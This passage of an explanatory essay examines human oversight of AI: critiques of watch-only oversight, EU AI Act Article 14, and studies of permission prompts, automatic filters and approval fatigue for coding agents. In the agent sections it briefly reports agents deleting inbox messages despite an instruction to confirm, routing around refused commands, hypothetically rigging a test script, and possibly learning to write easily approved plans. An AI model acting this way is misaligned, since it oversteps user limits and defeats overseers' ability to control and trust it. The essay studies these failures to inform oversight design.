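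Green's argument applies to requirements that an institution can meet just by assigning a person to watch. It doesn't show that oversight is useless where tests have found that it works, and Green doesn't claim that it is.

### Three replies

Designers can reply that oversight fails because systems make it difficult. Shared steering seems to have kept drivers more engaged than traded control did, and the triage professionals asked for visual explanations instead of text they had no time to read. This reply answers the first premise only if someone tests the improved design with real operators at a realistic pace, and it doesn't help the driver who has half a second left to act.

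Green's remedy is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system rather than the person who has to watch it. It also fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's (2021) view, as reported in *An absurdist ethics of AI*, that the system people need to control includes the institutions around the AI. But reviewers can also approve a proposal without understanding it, so the review needs people with the expertise and time to reject it.

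A third reply is to exercise control before deployment, as the engineers of the flood barrier did. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) suggests investing in prior control so that a soldier does not have to approve many of a robot's activities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept in principle that a commander can control a weapon this way, but they doubt that current procedures are sufficient. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to assess beforehand, including the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law where it will be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A busy general might sign the deployment order without checking these things, just as the hiring manager clicks "approve" without checking.

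The replies work best together. An institution can refuse systems that nobody could supervise, settle in advance whatever it can foresee, and leave the operator the decisions they have enough time and information to make. Operators can still be blamed unfairly unless courts and employers also limit their responsibility to what they could actually do, as the third property requires.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

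The European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include software for recruitment and for emergency patient triage. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

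- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate for police, border or asylum authorities may exempt them from it.

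These duties are not yet in force, because an amendment postponed them a few days before they were due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act does not cover systems built solely for military purposes, and Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

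Article 14 requires much more than a person's presence. It names automation bias, and its provision for overriding the system corresponds to the third of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' properties. It requires oversight while the system is in use, so a provider couldn't rely on careful prior instructions alone. But it requires that people be able to oversee a system, not that they succeed, and it sets no minimum time for a decision or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. People who are aware of automation bias may also still fail to resist it.

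A provider could therefore supply a manual, a warning and a stop button, and claim to have complied. Regulators will have to decide whether "effectively" requires evidence from tests with real overseers. In the triage experiment, the professionals who received advice could already disregard it, but they lacked an accurate idea of its source. A hospital could have corrected that before any patients arrived.

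## Permission requests from AI software agents

Unlike a missile battery or a moving car, an AI software agent can usually wait for a person to decide. Suppose a developer asks an agent to free some disk space on a server. The agent finds a folder named "old_uploads" and prepares a command to delete it. If it has to ask first and the developer is at lunch, the folder stays where it is and the job finishes an hour late. The delay does so little harm that the developer has time to look inside the folder. Many people who supervise such agents still approve requests without reading them.

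Much of the research concerns Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent by default asked for approval of every file change and every command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The volunteers who drove Fong's robot tired of its questions within an hour, whereas many developers now work with agents every day.

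### Four ways of asking permission

Agents use four main arrangements, often in combination:

| Arrangement | What happens to the delete command | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The agent waits until the developer agrees | Approval |
| Standing rules | A rule the developer set earlier allows the command, forbids it or makes the agent ask | Approval under "ask"; a decision in advance under "allow" and "never" |
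| Automatic filter | Another AI model judges the command, then lets it run or refers it to the developer | Approval for referred actions; at most a veto over the rest |
| Question from the agent | The agent asks whether anyone still needs the uploads | Collaborative control |

The veto in the third row is weaker than level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent runs a command as soon as the filter passes it. A developer who is watching can stop the agent's next step, but the agent may delete a folder before the developer has read its name.

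Standing rules resemble the constraints that users set for their Friday agents, but a standing rule can cover more than the user intended. An "allow" rule for all Python commands lets an agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that auto mode, the company's automatic filter, sets such broad rules aside.

Questions from the agent, like RockFinder's, depend on the machine detecting that it should ask. Instructing an agent to ask does not reliably make it ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A permission system is safer if a separate program holds the command back until the person answers.

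### An experiment with user-written rules

Standing rules seem like a good remedy for approval fatigue because they let people decide once, when they have time to think. Yan tested them in August 2026 in a preregistered experiment, with the outcomes and main analyses recorded before data collection. The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

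The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Approval of each action:** participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automatic filter:** a language model had judged each action beforehand. It let 8 run and referred 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaching ones.
- **Own policy:** participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations, ran automatically.

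| Result | Each action | Filter | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own policies therefore had the weakest protection. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the filter (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

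Yan also measured how many of the required actions went ahead, since an arrangement could block a lot of overreach just by blocking everything. The share was 94.1% with approval of each action, 96.9% with the filter, and also high with people's own policies. Yan had not set a margin in advance for calling the three equivalent, so the experiment does not show that they are.

Yan also predicted in advance that people's own policies would save time compared with approving each action, and that they would match people's earlier preferences better than the filter did. The data supported neither prediction. The 13-second difference in time could easily be chance. Over many days, the time saved on requests might outweigh the one-off work of setting rules, but this experiment covered only one short session.

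Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people for the own-policy group alone. These late recruits do not explain the result, because without them the gap between the own-policy group and the group asked to approve each action was 25 points. In that smaller sample, people with their own policies also allowed slightly more of the required actions than the other groups did.

### Why the rules protected so little

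Yan's explanation comes from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns in data already collected and are weaker evidence than the preregistered comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved more of the overreaching actions they saw than the other groups did:

| Overreaching action | Each action | Filter | Own policy |
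|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| All seven actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The last column includes only people whose rule was "ask", so it leaves out anyone who chose "never". That selection can't explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of overreaching actions still went through in the own-policy group when automatic blocks are counted as refusals and automatic runs as approvals.

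The number of requests doesn't explain the difference either, because the filter group saw about as many. Nor does the share of requests that were overreach, which was 39% when people approved each action, 52% when they wrote their own policies and 70% with the filter. The group that wrote its own policies had the highest approval rate, but its share of overreach was in the middle. People who had written rules may have assumed that anything unacceptable would no longer reach them, but this is a guess, because Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

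Some approvals of overreach were reasonable. Someone offered a lounge pass may want it, and no real money was at stake. Most people in all three groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless. But there are signs that people also approved actions they had not wanted at first. In 56 cases, participants with an "ask" rule had said beforehand that the assistant should never do such a thing unprompted, and they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

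They could also have protected their private information without interfering with the task, since none of the required actions used it. But only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Yan concludes that "ask" looks cautious when people choose it but is not a neutral compromise, because it leaves the decision to a later moment, when they may be more willing to say yes.

The filter had referred every overreaching action to the participants, who approved nearly half of them. Judged against the user's original request, the weak point was the participants' answers rather than the filter's choice of questions. Participants still reported a high sense of control under all three arrangements. Drivers' sense of control had likewise only loosely matched what they did in the simulator.

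Real rules could also fail when an action is put in the wrong category. The experiment avoided this problem by assigning every action to a category in advance. Yan built a separate prototype in which a language model sorts software tools by their likely consequences. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. Sending its uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but produced more needless requests.

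### What developers check and what they skip

Professional users might be more careful than Yan's participants, since they understand the commands and have to deal with the results. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of these said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file name.

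Participants paid more attention when they saw more risk. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Nearly all were more willing to allow read-only access, but 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data and 56% would never grant it administrator rights.

This is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as dangerous requests look dangerous. A developer would probably look twice at a request to delete "old_uploads", but might not at a request to run the project's usual tests, even if the agent has just edited the test script so that it also empties the folder. The developer would then be consenting to more than they realised, like the pilots who deleted altitude restrictions by selecting a parallel runway.

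Attention also declines with practice and under pressure. A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything," and would just test whether the result worked before shipping it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing. One of 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said that when really busy they might not even notice they had stopped thinking about the output.

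In these cases the time pressure comes from the project's deadline, since the agent would have waited for an answer. Giving people longer to respond to each request therefore wouldn't help. Approvals may improve more if a manager moves the delivery date than if a designer improves the prompt.

People who skip requests often plan to check the finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. They set limits beforehand, worked out a plan with the agent and reviewed the result, often using one of four shortcuts:

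- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They glanced over the changes and expected problems to stand out.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was unfamiliar to them.

One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Others were stricter, and one read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code behaved. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which were easier to leave without live monitoring, so the shortcuts may be riskier in longer jobs.

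Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people check an agent's code by having 36 participants do programming tasks with one. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the failure was visible. They often missed the defects that passed the checks, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence, and they remained highly confident. Developers who treat passing tests as proof that code is correct can therefore miss the defects that are hardest to find.

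### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic has much more data, though it was measuring its own product. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of the company's findings from early 2026, reports that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often but interrupt it more often too. Blockchain News reports from the same study that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

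AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that the agent also stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. These questions may catch some misunderstandings before they do harm, but their frequency does not show whether the agent asked about the decisions that mattered.

More recent figures suggest that many people want fewer requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, the tool the agent uses to run commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026), which also draws on Anthropic's data, reports that people approve 97% of requests to run a single command.

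The 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a person who judges every one correctly will approve 97%, and so might a person who refuses three at random. To tell the two people apart, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test. *Claude Code Auto Mode* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the company's automatic filter caught 89%. This is much better evidence that people were failing to check. It still needs independent confirmation, because Anthropic had an interest in the result and made the filter the default for many of its customers in August 2026. Paid testers may also be less careful with a practice project than developers are with their own.

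### Sound delegation or lost oversight

One reading of the usage data is that experienced users have learned where their attention is useful. A developer who ignores a hundred harmless edits but steps in when the agent accesses the customer database is supervising better than one who wearily approves every action, including that one. On this reading, the shift from approving each action to something like a veto is healthy, and the rise in interruptions shows that people are still watching.

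Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the opposing view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They apply the out-of-the-loop argument to agents and add that using agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. If companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that people approve more readily, which would further weaken human oversight.

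Mitchell and colleagues present this training loop as a potential problem, and much of their evidence for declining skills comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing. They anticipate the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent needs the user to authorise actions partway through a longer plan. This difference shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

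The increase in interruptions fits both readings. People who switch off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one, so they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people objected no more often than before. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caution that part of the shift to automatic approval may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences, because the default settings required manual approval.

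Turns can also differ in length. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new user's turns contain 5 actions each and an experienced user's contain 20. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns then interrupts once every 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% does so about once every 222. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns, but less than half as often per action.

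The first reading also requires that interrupting an agent works. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent did not get back on track after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Another person, interviewed by Salerno and colleagues, refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits. Refusing one command does not rule out every other way of reaching the same result, and current prompts give people little chance to say whether they object to the command or to the result.

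To separate the two readings, researchers would have to plant simulated harmful actions in people's ordinary work and follow the same users for months. They would record how many of these actions each person stopped, whether they did so before the simulated harm occurred, and how often they interrupted something harmless. Suppose new users stop 60 of 100 planted actions. If the same people stop 65 after six months while spending half as much time on routine requests, they have learned to direct their attention. If they stop 20, they have drifted out of the loop, even if they interrupt the agent often.

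A second test could have the same people do some of the work without an agent, to see whether their skills had declined. Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers use planted errors, or "canaries", to detect failing oversight. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

### Design changes tested on people

Automatic filters have the most evidence behind them. In Yan's experiment, a filter cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, and people who used it blocked only slightly less overreach than people asked to approve every action. Anthropic's test suggests that a filter can also catch far more dangerous commands than people do. But Yan cites an independent stress test in which automatic permission systems missed some attempts by agents to exceed their permissions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.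 A command can also be technically safe but unwanted by the user, as with the lounge pass.

Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. The preference makes sense because an early error can spoil everything that follows, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors that way. An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan, and users seem to reject plans more often than single commands. A plan shows them the purpose as well as the steps, though the agent may not follow it.

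Most other proposals have not been tested with people supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues list breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having people record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. Answering first helped in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, but the participants were not supervising agents. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This would give the user a clear chance to veto an action instead of a vague possibility of interrupting it.

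Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests state whether an action can be undone and how. For the folder on the server, "Delete old_uploads? 14,000 files, no backup" gives the developer a reason to stop, which "Allow this command?" lacks. An inexpensive experiment could compare the two versions. It would have to include many routine requests and run for longer than 11 minutes, the average length of Yan's sessions, because developers who heed a warning on the first day may be clicking past it by the end of the month.
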